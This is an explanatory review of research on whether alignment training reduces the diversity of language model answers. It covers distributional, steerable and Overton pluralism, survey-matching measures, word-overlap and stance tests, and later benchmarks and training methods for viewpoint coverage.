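# From Distributional to Overton Pluralism: does alignment shrink the diversity of language model answers?

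## The question and the three kinds of pluralism

Alignment is the further training that turns a language model from a predictor of text into an assistant. It makes the model's answers more useful but also more alike, so five answers from an aligned model to one question resemble each other more than five from the same model before alignment. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether people lose anything of value in that change. For the open-ended questions they tested, they found that people mostly do not. The lost content was largely unhelpful, and a single aligned answer often combined points that the unaligned model had spread across several. They also found that a suitable prompt could get much the same answers from the unaligned model without further training.

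The two kinds of pluralism in the paper's title come from a taxonomy that another group published a few months earlier. How reassuring the finding is depends on what those terms mean.

### Base models, aligned models and samples

A base model has learned from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) how likely each token is to come next. To produce text, a program picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The finished response is called a sample, and one prompt can yield many different samples because every pick is random. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower values favor the likelier tokens.

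This training does not make a base model helpful. On a web page, a question might come before an answer, a joke, more questions or code, and a base model may continue in any of these ways. One of the five base-model samples that Lake and colleagues use as an illustration is a block of JSON, a format in which programs exchange data. Post-training narrows the range of responses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well.

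Some of the narrowing is intended, such as the removal of wrong answers to math problems. The worry is about questions on which people reasonably differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposed roadmap to "pluralistic alignment", objected that RLHF fits a model to an average human preference. That treats disagreement between people as noise, when it is information about what different people want. Lake and colleagues had a similar concern, because earlier studies had reported large drops in diversity after alignment, just as demand was growing for models that suit people with different preferences.

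### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues begin with two grades of answer. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or with which the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree. A reasonable answer needs less: suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the agreement of "significant swaths" of the population. Developers may add limits of their own, for safety, say. The Overton window of a question x is then the set of all its reasonable answers:

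W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

The name comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

A model shows Overton pluralism if its output for x covers the whole of W(x). A set of responses can do this, and so can one response that synthesizes them. Picking a single reasonable answer and leaving out the rest fails the test, as does presenting an answer from outside the window. Steerable pluralism is the ability to take on a given perspective faithfully: the user or developer supplies an attribute, such as a value, a culture or a school of philosophy, and the response has to be consistent with it or follow from it. Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. Given a reference population G, the model must give every response y as often as G does:

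P(the model answers y to x) = P(a member of G answers y to x)

Sorensen and colleagues illustrate all three kinds with one contested question, whether governments may moderate the social media content that the public sees. An Overton-pluralistic model replies that many people reject such moderation because it endangers liberty, that others accept it to prevent terrorism, and that a few think it necessary for sovereignty. A steerably pluralistic model takes a side on request, answering that no moderation is acceptable when steered toward freedom and allowing moderation of terrorist content and threats when steered toward security. A distributionally pluralistic model also takes one side per response, but without instructions about which. Over many samples, each side appears in proportion to its support in the population, so if 60% of people put liberty first, about 60% of the samples should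 too.

Such a percentage exists only for a specified population. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), 20% of Americans called gambling morally acceptable, 29% morally wrong and 50% not a moral issue. The Japanese figures were 29%, 40% and 30%. In Indonesia, 89% called it morally wrong and 3% morally acceptable. No single set of frequencies fits all three countries, and varied answers don't necessarily fit any of them. A model that chose among the three options at random, with equal probability, would come fairly close to the Japanese figures by luck but would be far from the Indonesian ones.

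The Overton window also depends on a population, but less precisely. Someone must decide whether a view held by 3% of Indonesians has significant support, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest a minimum threshold as one way to decide. Above the threshold, the exact share no longer matters, so an Overton answer can be accused of false balance. A distributional model has the opposite problem of repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

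Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may be unable to satisfy both definitions. A model that always responds to questions about censorship with a balanced summary of everyone's positions is giving an answer that few people in the population would give.

### Measuring the distance from human answers

Sorensen and colleagues also hypothesize that current alignment methods can reduce distributional pluralism, measured against the population of internet users. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting each continuation about as often as it occurs in the data, which is close to the definition of distributional pluralism, but alignment training has no such reward.

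To test this they compared models with surveys, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same answer options, let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log [P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log [Q(i)/M(i)]

and the distance is its square root. It is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for distributions with no option in common. On the gambling question Americans and Japanese stand about 0.18 apart by this measure. A model that always gave the most common American answer, "not a moral issue", would stand about 0.55 from the Americans. It would agree with half of them and still represent them much worse than the Japanese do.

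The test used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national opinion surveys, and the 120 items of the Machine Personality Inventory, which had about 600,000 human responses from around the world. Each prompt began with a few example questions that showed the format. Sorensen and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to every answer letter, rather than having it write text, and averaged the results over five prompts in which the example answers varied at random.

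| Model before and after alignment | Distance from US survey answers | Distance on the personality test |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

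Every aligned model was farther from American opinion than its base model. The one reversal is GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that result because they could not confirm that the "before" model was the base of the "after" model, and OpenAI had withdrawn the original models. For scale, they put the distance between the American and Japanese answers at 0.26. Even the base models represented both publics poorly.

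Sorensen and colleagues ran a check that helps separate what the base models knew about American opinion from what they gained just by spreading their probabilities. They shuffled the answer labels on each model's distribution, which keeps the spread but changes which answer gets which probability. Shuffling increased Llama 2 7B's distance from the American answers from 0.43 to 0.51, still less than the aligned model's 0.56. The same pattern holds for Llama 2 13B and Gemma. So a good part of the base models' lead came from spread alone. Aligned models concentrated their probability on one or two options, which this measure penalizes heavily on questions that divide people.

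These models are several generations old, but the result has held up on newer ones. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and aligned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, ranging from opinion surveys to random draws from an urn. The aligned model was farther from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons, all except Llama 3.1 on the urn. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3's divergence from the target was 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the aligned one. The square roots of these divergences give distances of roughly 0.31 and 0.52, similar to the older Gemma's.

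The base models look better in this comparison than they would in use, because the calculation leaves out the probability a model puts on invalid answers. The base models, which were prompted without examples, put about half of their probability on such answers.

*Spectrum Tuning* also offers a remedy, which is to fine-tune models on tasks chosen because their answers vary, with many answers from the same source in each training sequence. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 such tasks, trained on some and kept the rest for testing. The resulting models came closer to the target distributions than their base models in 10 of the 21 comparisons, matched the base models in 10 and did worse in one. Fine-tuning therefore need not pull a model away from a population's answers, and whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

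Alignment does not necessarily remove a model's knowledge of how opinion divides. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gave 59 economic questions from a Pew survey to three pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Each model answered in free text as if it were a survey participant, and separately stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The error was the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the survey's. In the largest Olmo pair, the aligned model was worse than the base model at reproducing the survey's distribution in free text (an error of 0.427 against 0.274) but better at stating the percentages (0.185 against 0.223).

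The spread of answers matters here too. Assigning equal probability to every option would have scored 0.271, no worse than the base model's free-text answers. But on a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, the base models beat that baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons.

### The gap, and the study that entered it

None of these experiments says much about Overton pluralism. A model that must answer with a letter has no room to lay out a debate, and a model that would have laid one out, given the chance, gets no credit for it. Sorensen and colleagues left open whether RLHF moves models toward Overton pluralism. It might, they thought, to the extent that users prefer comprehensive answers. But people also like assertive ones, which pushes the other way. (By October 2025 the question looked more settled to the first author. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture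 at Stanford, said that current post-training increases Overton pluralism and often reduces the distributional kind.)

Lake and colleagues studied the question using long answers instead of multiple-choice letters, with two sets of English questions. ConflictingQA supplied 434 short questions on controversial topics. A yes or no could technically answer each one, but a good response would say more. The other 50 questions came from LIMA, a fine-tuning dataset drawn partly from forums such as Reddit. Lake and colleagues hand-picked questions with several valid answers, such as who the greatest woman in history is, and excluded coding, rewriting and summarization tasks. They call this subset LIMA-OE, for "open-ended".

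The main comparison covers three setups based on Meta's Llama 2 7B. In the first, the base model answered without any examples. In the second, the same model answered with URIAL, a fixed prompt with instructions and three example exchanges that makes a base model behave more like an assistant. The third used Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had aligned by training. GPT-3.5 Turbo served as an outside reference, and Mistral 7B and its aligned version were added for the imitation tests. Lake and colleagues drew five samples per question at temperature 0.5, so even the base model's answers varied less than they would have if sampled from its raw probabilities. They used GPT-4 to assess each answer's quality, missing content and stance. The models are small and now old, and Lake and colleagues cautioned that larger ones might behave differently.

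Lake, Choi and Durrett released *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* as a preprint in June 2024. They presented a version at the Pluralistic Alignment workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, and published the final version in the 2025 proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They state their thesis most bluntly in the workshop abstract, where they describe a shift between kinds of pluralism "rather than an overall reduction in response diversity".

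Lake and colleagues use "distributional pluralism" in a different sense from the original. They mean a model's ability to surface diverse information across samples, and they measure it by how few words the samples share. Their experiments have no population G or survey for the model to match. The distinction between distributional and Overton pluralism has been unclear elsewhere too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reclassified one paper from distributional to Overton because it measured coverage of human responses, not their frequency. Lake and colleagues use the base model as their baseline, so their experiments can show what alignment removes from its answers, but they would not detect that a viewpoint is missing if the base model never produced it.

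## Less variety between samples, and what disappears

Lake and colleagues first confirmed that their own models showed the loss of variety that earlier studies had reported. They measured it by word overlap, with a score they call Self-Sim. For each question they drew five samples and turned each one into a set of stems. To do this they deleted very common words such as "the" and "is", cut the remaining words to their roots, so that "planet" and "planets" counted as one, and kept each stem once however often it occurred. For every pair of samples they computed the Jaccard similarity, the number of stems that both sets share divided by the number in either:

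J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one answer reduces to {pluto, dwarf, planet} and another to {pluto, planet, orbit, sun}, they share two of five distinct stems, so J is 0.4. Five samples make ten pairs, and Self-Sim is the average J over those pairs. A model's score is its average Self-Sim over all questions. The table also lists GPT-4's helpfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, and the average answer length in words.

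| Model | ConflictingQA: Self-Sim | Helpfulness | Words | LIMA-OE: Self-Sim | Helpfulness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.17 | 2.21 | 37 | 0.11 | 3.08 | 149 |
| Llama 2 with URIAL | 0.23 | 4.00 | 203 | 0.24 | 4.34 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 412 | 0.34 | 4.94 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 4.37 | 98 | 0.36 | 4.90 | 355 |

From the base model to Chat, Self-Sim doubled on ConflictingQA and tripled on LIMA-OE. Two answers with equal numbers of stems share about 29% of them at a similarity of 0.17 and about 53% at 0.36. Helpfulness also rose by roughly two points, and answers to ConflictingQA became eleven times as long. Length can't fully explain the increase in similarity, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to ConflictingQA were the most alike of all at 98 words. Training can't fully explain it either, since the URIAL prompt alone produced some of the increase.

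Self-Sim measures how much a model's answers vary without comparing them to the opinions of any population, so it is weaker than distributional pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it. A model that matched Indonesian opinion on gambling would tend to have a high Self-Sim, because it would give the same verdict in most samples.

### Setting base samples against an aligned answer

To find out what had gone missing, Lake and colleagues took an answer from Llama 2 Chat as a reference and compared five base-model samples with it. They used two scores for how well the reference covered each sample. Cover-LEX is the Jaccard similarity between the sample and the reference. For Cover-SEM, GPT-4 read both texts and gave a score from 1, for a sample of completely new information, to 5, for a sample that added nothing. (The prompt printed in their appendix numbers the scale in the opposite direction.)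 They told GPT-4 to ignore whether the new information was true, relevant or helpful, and had it rate each sample's helpfulness separately. They also ran the same test on samples that the base model produced with URIAL.

The base samples that the reference covered poorly were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the reference already contained. Useful content suppressed by alignment would show up as base samples that are both helpful and poorly covered. Lake and colleagues concluded that the aligned model "does not lose much high-quality information". Their test was strict in one respect, because it counted a point as missing if one Chat answer left it out, even if another Chat sample would have included it.

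From Distributional to Overton Pluralism uses a question about what medicine to take for a cold to show the kind of content that disappears. One base sample recommended acetaminophen or ibuprofen, and another a hot bath, fluids and rest. A third explained how pharmacologists classify drugs, and a fourth warned against needless antibiotics. The fifth was the block of JSON, which reads like a prescription record: paracetamol, two tablets four times a day, and Piriton, an antihistamine, one tablet twice a day for three days. The Chat answer includes most of the advice but nothing like the JSON.

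Few people would miss that block as an answer, but it contains doses that some people with a cold would want to know. GPT-4 rated how helpful each whole sample was, while the loss is only the part missing from the reference. A useful fact in a clumsy answer therefore counts as an unhelpful loss.

### How far the inference holds

Word overlap is a poor measure of missing information when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose a base sample has 20 stems and a Chat answer has 200, including all of those 20. Cover-LEX is then 20/200, or 0.10, although nothing is missing. Dividing by the sample's own 20 stems would give 1. In one real case, a base sample answered whether Pluto is a planet with only "Pluto is NOT a planet." It scored 0.02 against a Chat answer that reaches the same verdict after several paragraphs of reasons. On ConflictingQA, the average base sample had 37 words against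 Chat's 412 and scored 0.04. It could hardly have scored far above 0.1 even if Chat had repeated every word of it.

Length alone can produce the pattern that Lake and colleagues found. Short samples get low coverage because of how coverage is calculated, and they tend to get low helpfulness ratings because they offer little detail. Low coverage and low helpfulness would therefore occur together regardless of what alignment removed. The effect is milder on LIMA-OE, where the base samples are longer, but the Cover-LEX results are still weak evidence.

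Cover-SEM is better because GPT-4 should recognize the Pluto sentence as redundant, however long the rest of the text is. But the scale measures what proportion of a sample is new. A long, careful answer with one argument that Chat never makes would score 4, as mostly covered, while a single line containing only that argument would score 1. A lost argument is therefore easiest to overlook in the samples most likely to be helpful.

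The base model also produced few helpful samples that could be lost. Its samples averaged 2.21 for helpfulness on ConflictingQA, so most of them could only count as unhelpful losses if they disappeared. The URIAL samples partly make up for this, since they were much more helpful and Chat covered them better. But URIAL isn't a neutral test of what a base model can produce, because its instructions ask for safe, socially responsible answers and permit refusals on controversial topics, which are the topics in ConflictingQA.

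GPT-4 supplied both the helpfulness ratings and the semantic coverage scores, and it is itself an aligned model. If it gives higher ratings to answers that sound like an assistant's, it will rate samples that resemble Chat's answer as helpful as well as covered. Lake and colleagues argue that the known biases of such judges don't distort a comparison of similar systems under a fixed protocol, and in a small manual check they generally agreed with GPT-4's ordering. This is a fair defense of the average scores in the table, but it is less reassuring for the missing-information test, where an aligned judge might give a low rating to a blunt dissenting answer that is valuable.

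The sampling temperature of 0.5 may have hidden some losses too. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the choice between a majority view and a minority view depends on one word, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.988 and 0.012. The chance that at least one of five samples contains the minority view falls from 41% to 6%. If the view never appears in the base samples, its absence from the aligned answer can't be counted as a loss.

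*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B at a temperature of 1 on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Ten base samples fell into 9.26 clusters on average, and ten aligned samples into 3.58. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten aligned samples fell into one cluster, compared with 1% for the base model. According to the paper, the base answers were factually meaningful, not random text. This is weak evidence against the idea that alignment removes only junk. The clusters depend on shared word pairs, so two phrasings of one claim can count as different answers, and a meaningful answer may still be the misconception.

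### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity across the stages of post-training. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release the versions saved during training. They tested 13 versions, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summarization and mathematics to fiction and contested questions of value, and drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

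The versions form three lineages from one base model. Think models reason at length before they answer, and are fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. Instruct models answer directly, after fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources. Instruct training starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so the two lineages are not independent. Both then go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. In the RL-Zero lineage, developers apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

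To compare meanings, Karouzos and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Semantic variety is the average distance between these lists for outputs to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
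|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended with about the same variety, but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, because text from two teacher models covers a narrow range, and a model that learns to reproduce it loses variety at once, leaving little for DPO to remove. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but also much of the base model's unreliability. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

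Some of the steepest losses came on the tasks most relevant to pluralism. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think lineage had lost 75% of the base model's semantic variety after fine-tuning and 78% by the end of training. The effective number of different answers among 16 outputs fell from 4.6 to 1.6.

Variety of wording did not follow variety of meaning, and it rose on 10 of the 15 tasks in the Think lineage. In fiction writing, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model wrote more similar stories in more varied language. Lake and colleagues found more word overlap after alignment, but their measure, Self-Sim, compares one answer with another. Karouzos and colleagues pool all the outputs and count distinct word sequences, with a correction for length, so a rich vocabulary within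 each answer raises their score.

The fall in variety on PRISM does not prove that any viewpoint vanished. If every answer lays out the same set of positions, the answers will be close in meaning even though no position is gone. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can detect a narrower distribution but cannot determine which perspectives it has lost.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

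On six tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues tested directly whether quality control explains the loss of variety. They measured semantic variety among all outputs and then among the correct ones alone. If post-training only removed errors, the correct outputs would stay as varied as before, so the share of the overall fall that also appears among them is real narrowing.

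That share was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. It was 57–64% on the mathematics tasks. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems.

The MBPP figure of 38% is doubtful. The paper's appendix shows that variety among all MBPP outputs fell by 0.202 between the base model and the final Think model, from 0.291 to 0.089. Among correct outputs it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064. That makes 65% of the loss real narrowing, and the same calculation for Instruct gives 62%. The 38% may instead be the share of the loss that comes from removed errors. The HumanEval figure is weak for a different reason. The base model solved few of the problems, and the calculation includes only problems with at least two correct outputs.

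Karouzos and colleagues present the split as a reply to Lake and colleagues. They think those who call the loss of diversity harmful and those who call it quality control are each partly right, to a degree that varies by task. Another of their experiments fits the quality-control view better than their own summary suggests. They made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and they report that this did not restore variety on any task. But their figures show the final model's semantic variety roughly doubling on the three summarization tasks, while the summaries became much worse. On one set of news articles, a model acting as judge preferred 98% of the summaries written with reasoning to the reference summaries, but only 50% of those written without it.

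Varied answers can be useful together even when many of them are wrong. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, but 80% when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common answer among 16. For the Think model, whose 16 answers were nearly identical, the gain was only 0.4 points. Think was still far more accurate on a single attempt than the base model was with 16.

This doesn't settle the matter for the open-ended questions in ConflictingQA and LIMA-OE, which have no answer key. IFEval is perhaps the most similar of the six tasks, since its instructions leave most of the content open, and it shows the most real narrowing. But an IFEval output is "correct" as long as it obeys the instruction. Rambling text that stays under the word limit counts, so some of the 83.4% may be poor writing that isn't worth keeping. On open-ended questions, someone has to judge which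 outputs are good, which raises the same difficulty as GPT-4's ratings.

### Variety among good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured diversity without an answer key. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify the input data but no particular task, so a model can write any function. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result for every test input. Two programs differ if their results differ on any of those inputs. In its simplest form, "effective semantic diversity" is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples.

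Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 are valid, and those 4 all do different things. An aligned model also writes 32, of which 24 are valid, and those 24 do 12 different things. The base model's valid programs are more varied, but the aligned model has produced three times as many different working programs. In the actual results, post-trained models likewise had higher effective diversity than base models, and models trained on preferences had more than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But the preference-trained models' valid programs were more repetitive than those of the fine-tuned models. On 100 story-writing prompts, preference training also raised effective diversity, although a language model judged the quality there.

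This supports Lake and colleagues in the case of someone who draws a fixed number of samples and uses them without filtering, since the aligned model gives that person more distinct answers worth having. But the repetition among valid programs suggests that preference training removes some of the variety among acceptable answers along with the failures.

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such variety. They first measured the trade-off between diversity and quality on open-ended chat prompts. Ten answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B contained 8.13 distinct ones on average, and a reward model, which predicts human ratings, gave them a mean score of 1.28. Ten answers from the aligned version contained only 2.58 distinct ones on average, but their mean score was 7.62.

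Wang and colleagues' method switches between the base and aligned models word by word within a single answer. The most successful rule takes the next word from the base model when that model is uncertain, meaning that its most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold. The aligned model supplies punctuation and formatting. Raising the threshold increases variety but lowers quality. Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the best competing methods that need no further training. Four human annotators also compared the mixture with the aligned model alone, at settings where the automatic quality scores were almost equal. On NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that invite varied answers, they found the mixture more diverse in 79% of comparisons and rated its quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the aligned model. Mixing two aligned models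 gained very little, so the extra variety evidently came from the base model.

Bringing back some of what alignment suppressed did not make the answers worse, which suggests that not all of it was unhelpful. This result is compatible with Lake and colleagues' more careful claim that little of value is lost on the questions they tested, because the type of question matters. Wang and colleagues note that when a user asks for a summer trip suggestion in the United States, an aligned model often repeats the same destination. Its answers then leave out the other good destinations, unless it lists several in one answer.

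## Several viewpoints in one answer

An aligned model that gives nearly the same answer every time can still serve a reader well if that answer includes the alternatives. Longer answers have room for more viewpoints but don't necessarily include them, so Lake and colleagues looked at which side each answer took.

### The stance test

Llama 2, Llama 2 with URIAL and Llama 2 Chat each generated five responses to every ConflictingQA question, and GPT-4 labeled each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". "Both" meant that the response contained information from the positive and the negative perspective, and "other" meant that it was off topic or never answered the question. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore helpfulness, fluency and factual accuracy.

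Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", and relatively few were "both". After alignment, most were "both".

Lake and colleagues also measured how consistently a model took the same stance on a question. If p(s) is the share of the five samples with stance s, the entropy of the stances in bits is

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Five samples can split among four labels in only six ways, so entropy has only six possible values.

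| How the five samples split | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.92 |

Chat was much more consistent than the base model, and the URIAL prompt also made the base model more consistent. Consistency alone could be good or bad, because five answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are all "yes", all "both", or all irrelevant. The drop in entropy is reassuring only because "both" became so common at the same time.

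The base model may also have covered both sides, but across several samples. If three of its samples are "yes" and two are "no", a person who reads all five gets both sides, and a set of responses can also count as Overton-pluralistic. After alignment, a person who reads only one answer, as most chatbot users do, gets both sides too.

Overall shares can also hide shifts toward a single viewpoint, since the chat model could answer "both" on most questions but settle on one side of a few where the base model was split. Lake and colleagues found no evidence that alignment systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but the shares they present are totals over all questions, not question-by-question comparisons.

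### When "both" is too little or too much

A "both" answer meets the definition of Overton pluralism only if there are exactly two reasonable positions and the answer states each fairly. The label doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, one ConflictingQA question is whether humans are fundamentally good or evil. Some people would say that humans are neither, or that it depends on how they grow up, and an answer that presented only the cases for good and for evil would leave those views out. An answer could also spend six paragraphs on one side and one sentence on the other and still fit GPT-4's description of "both".

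On other questions, answering "both" may give one side too much credit. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, created ConflictingQA to study which web pages sway a model when the pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write questions in categories ranging from pharmacology to web design, and they looked for unambiguous questions on which websites give conflicting answers. A question could therefore count as controversial because websites disagree about it, even if experts do not.

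For example, one question in the dataset is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Apart from birds, dinosaurs died out tens of millions of years before the first humans. An answer that gave the creationist and scientific accounts equal standing would be false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side. A good answer might also mention both accounts but explain why the creationist one is wrong. GPT-4 could label either answer "both" because it ignored factual accuracy.

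The definition of the Overton window doesn't fully settle such cases, because a false belief could enter the window by being popular.

Chat sometimes combined incompatible positions. In one example from Lake and colleagues, Chat was asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases. Chat replied that entropy always will increase, but concluded two paragraphs later that it "does not necessarily always increase". The answer includes both positions, but it is not pluralistic because it contradicts itself.

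Later aligned models seem to avoid false balance on the best-known scientific questions. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, while varying how skeptical the user sounded. A judge model scored the answers for false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed near 0 at every level of skepticism. When the user sounded doubtful, Llama 3.1's answers stated the consensus on climate change more strongly, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. Developers have good reason to get these three topics right. ConflictingQA also includes the question of whether compression garments improve athletic performance, where a reader would find it much harder to notice that a balanced answer was wrong.

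Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models and English-only questions, and that they did not look for viewpoints missing from the base model, which they call a crucial source of underrepresentation across cultures. They warn against treating their results as evidence that language models will handle diverse viewpoints well when the stakes are high. Researchers have to start from what people think to find views that no model produces.

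### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this with a test called OvertonBench. Its 60 questions are more open than yes-or-no questions, which the researchers consider too unrealistic for a benchmark. Of these, 15 are about US politics and 45 are about subjects such as religion, family and work. The 1,208 participants were politically and demographically representative of the United States.

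Each participant took three questions. For each one, the participant wrote a short opinion, rated answers from eight models, and voted on at least ten opinions by other participants. The rating ran from 1 to 5, according to how well the answer represented the participant's own perspective. Poole-Dayan and colleagues then used the votes to sort people into clusters, so that people who agreed with the same statements ended up together. Each cluster stands for one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the cluster's members give it an average rating of at least 4. For a model M and a question x,

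Coverage(M, x) = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

A model's score is its average coverage over the questions.

One question was whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found three clusters: 49 people wanted strict rules, 8 wanted no regulation, and 3 wanted regulation that takes account of the economy. OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules and covered only the largest cluster. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and covered only the smallest. Both models therefore scored 1/3, although o4-mini's cluster contained 82% of the people and Llama 4 Maverick's contained 5%. A compromise is a separate viewpoint, so recommending one is different from describing the views on either side.

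Over all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.351 (Google's Gemma 3 27B) and 0.417 (DeepSeek V3) out of a possible 1. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions, where o4-mini came first. On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

The score is only a rough measure of how much reasonable opinion an answer covers, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that a model leaves out 60% of it. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the method typically sorted them into seven to ten clusters, some with a single member. A view that one person held counts as much as a view that 49 people held. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted the clusters by size, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.48. The clusters also overlap, since participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from outside it. People may also give a low rating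 to an answer that mentions their view fairly, because it gives equal space to five others. The participants never rated an answer written to cover every viewpoint, so nobody knows how close to 1 a real answer could come.

Even so, the models left out views that other models included. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight answers covers it, coverage rises to 0.69, much higher than for the best single answer.

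Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a possible conflict between pluralism and political neutrality. For seven of the models, they compared coverage on the political questions with an earlier study's ratings of partisan slant. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 (negative slant scores mean a lean toward the Democrats). The researchers suggest that a model can appear neutral by giving a generic centrist answer that omits minority views. This is plausible, and the carbon example shows how it could happen, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The correlation depends on o4-mini, which had both the highest coverage and the strongest slant, and is close to zero in their figures without it.

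OvertonBench tested eight post-trained models and no base model, so it shows that aligned models fall short of full coverage, but not that alignment is the cause. This result is compatible with the stance test, because an aligned answer can contain more positions than a base model's answer and still leave most groups of people feeling poorly represented.

### Training for coverage

If ordinary alignment leaves gaps in the viewpoints a model covers, developers can try rewarding coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with several small, already aligned models. Their starting dataset paired each social situation with at least five distinct perspectives. ChatGPT had generated the original perspectives, and people had reviewed them. After some supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to answer with a list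 of perspectives followed by a readable summary.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A similarity model matches the perspectives in an answer with those in the reference collection, using each perspective at most once. The main reward depends on the share of reference perspectives that are matched. A smaller reward depends on how many of the answer's perspectives are distinct, and a third depends on format.

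Without the reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer during training, because a model could raise its chance of a match by adding more text. Too much weight on distinctness reduced coverage. Fu and colleagues settled on weighting coverage five times as heavily as distinctness.

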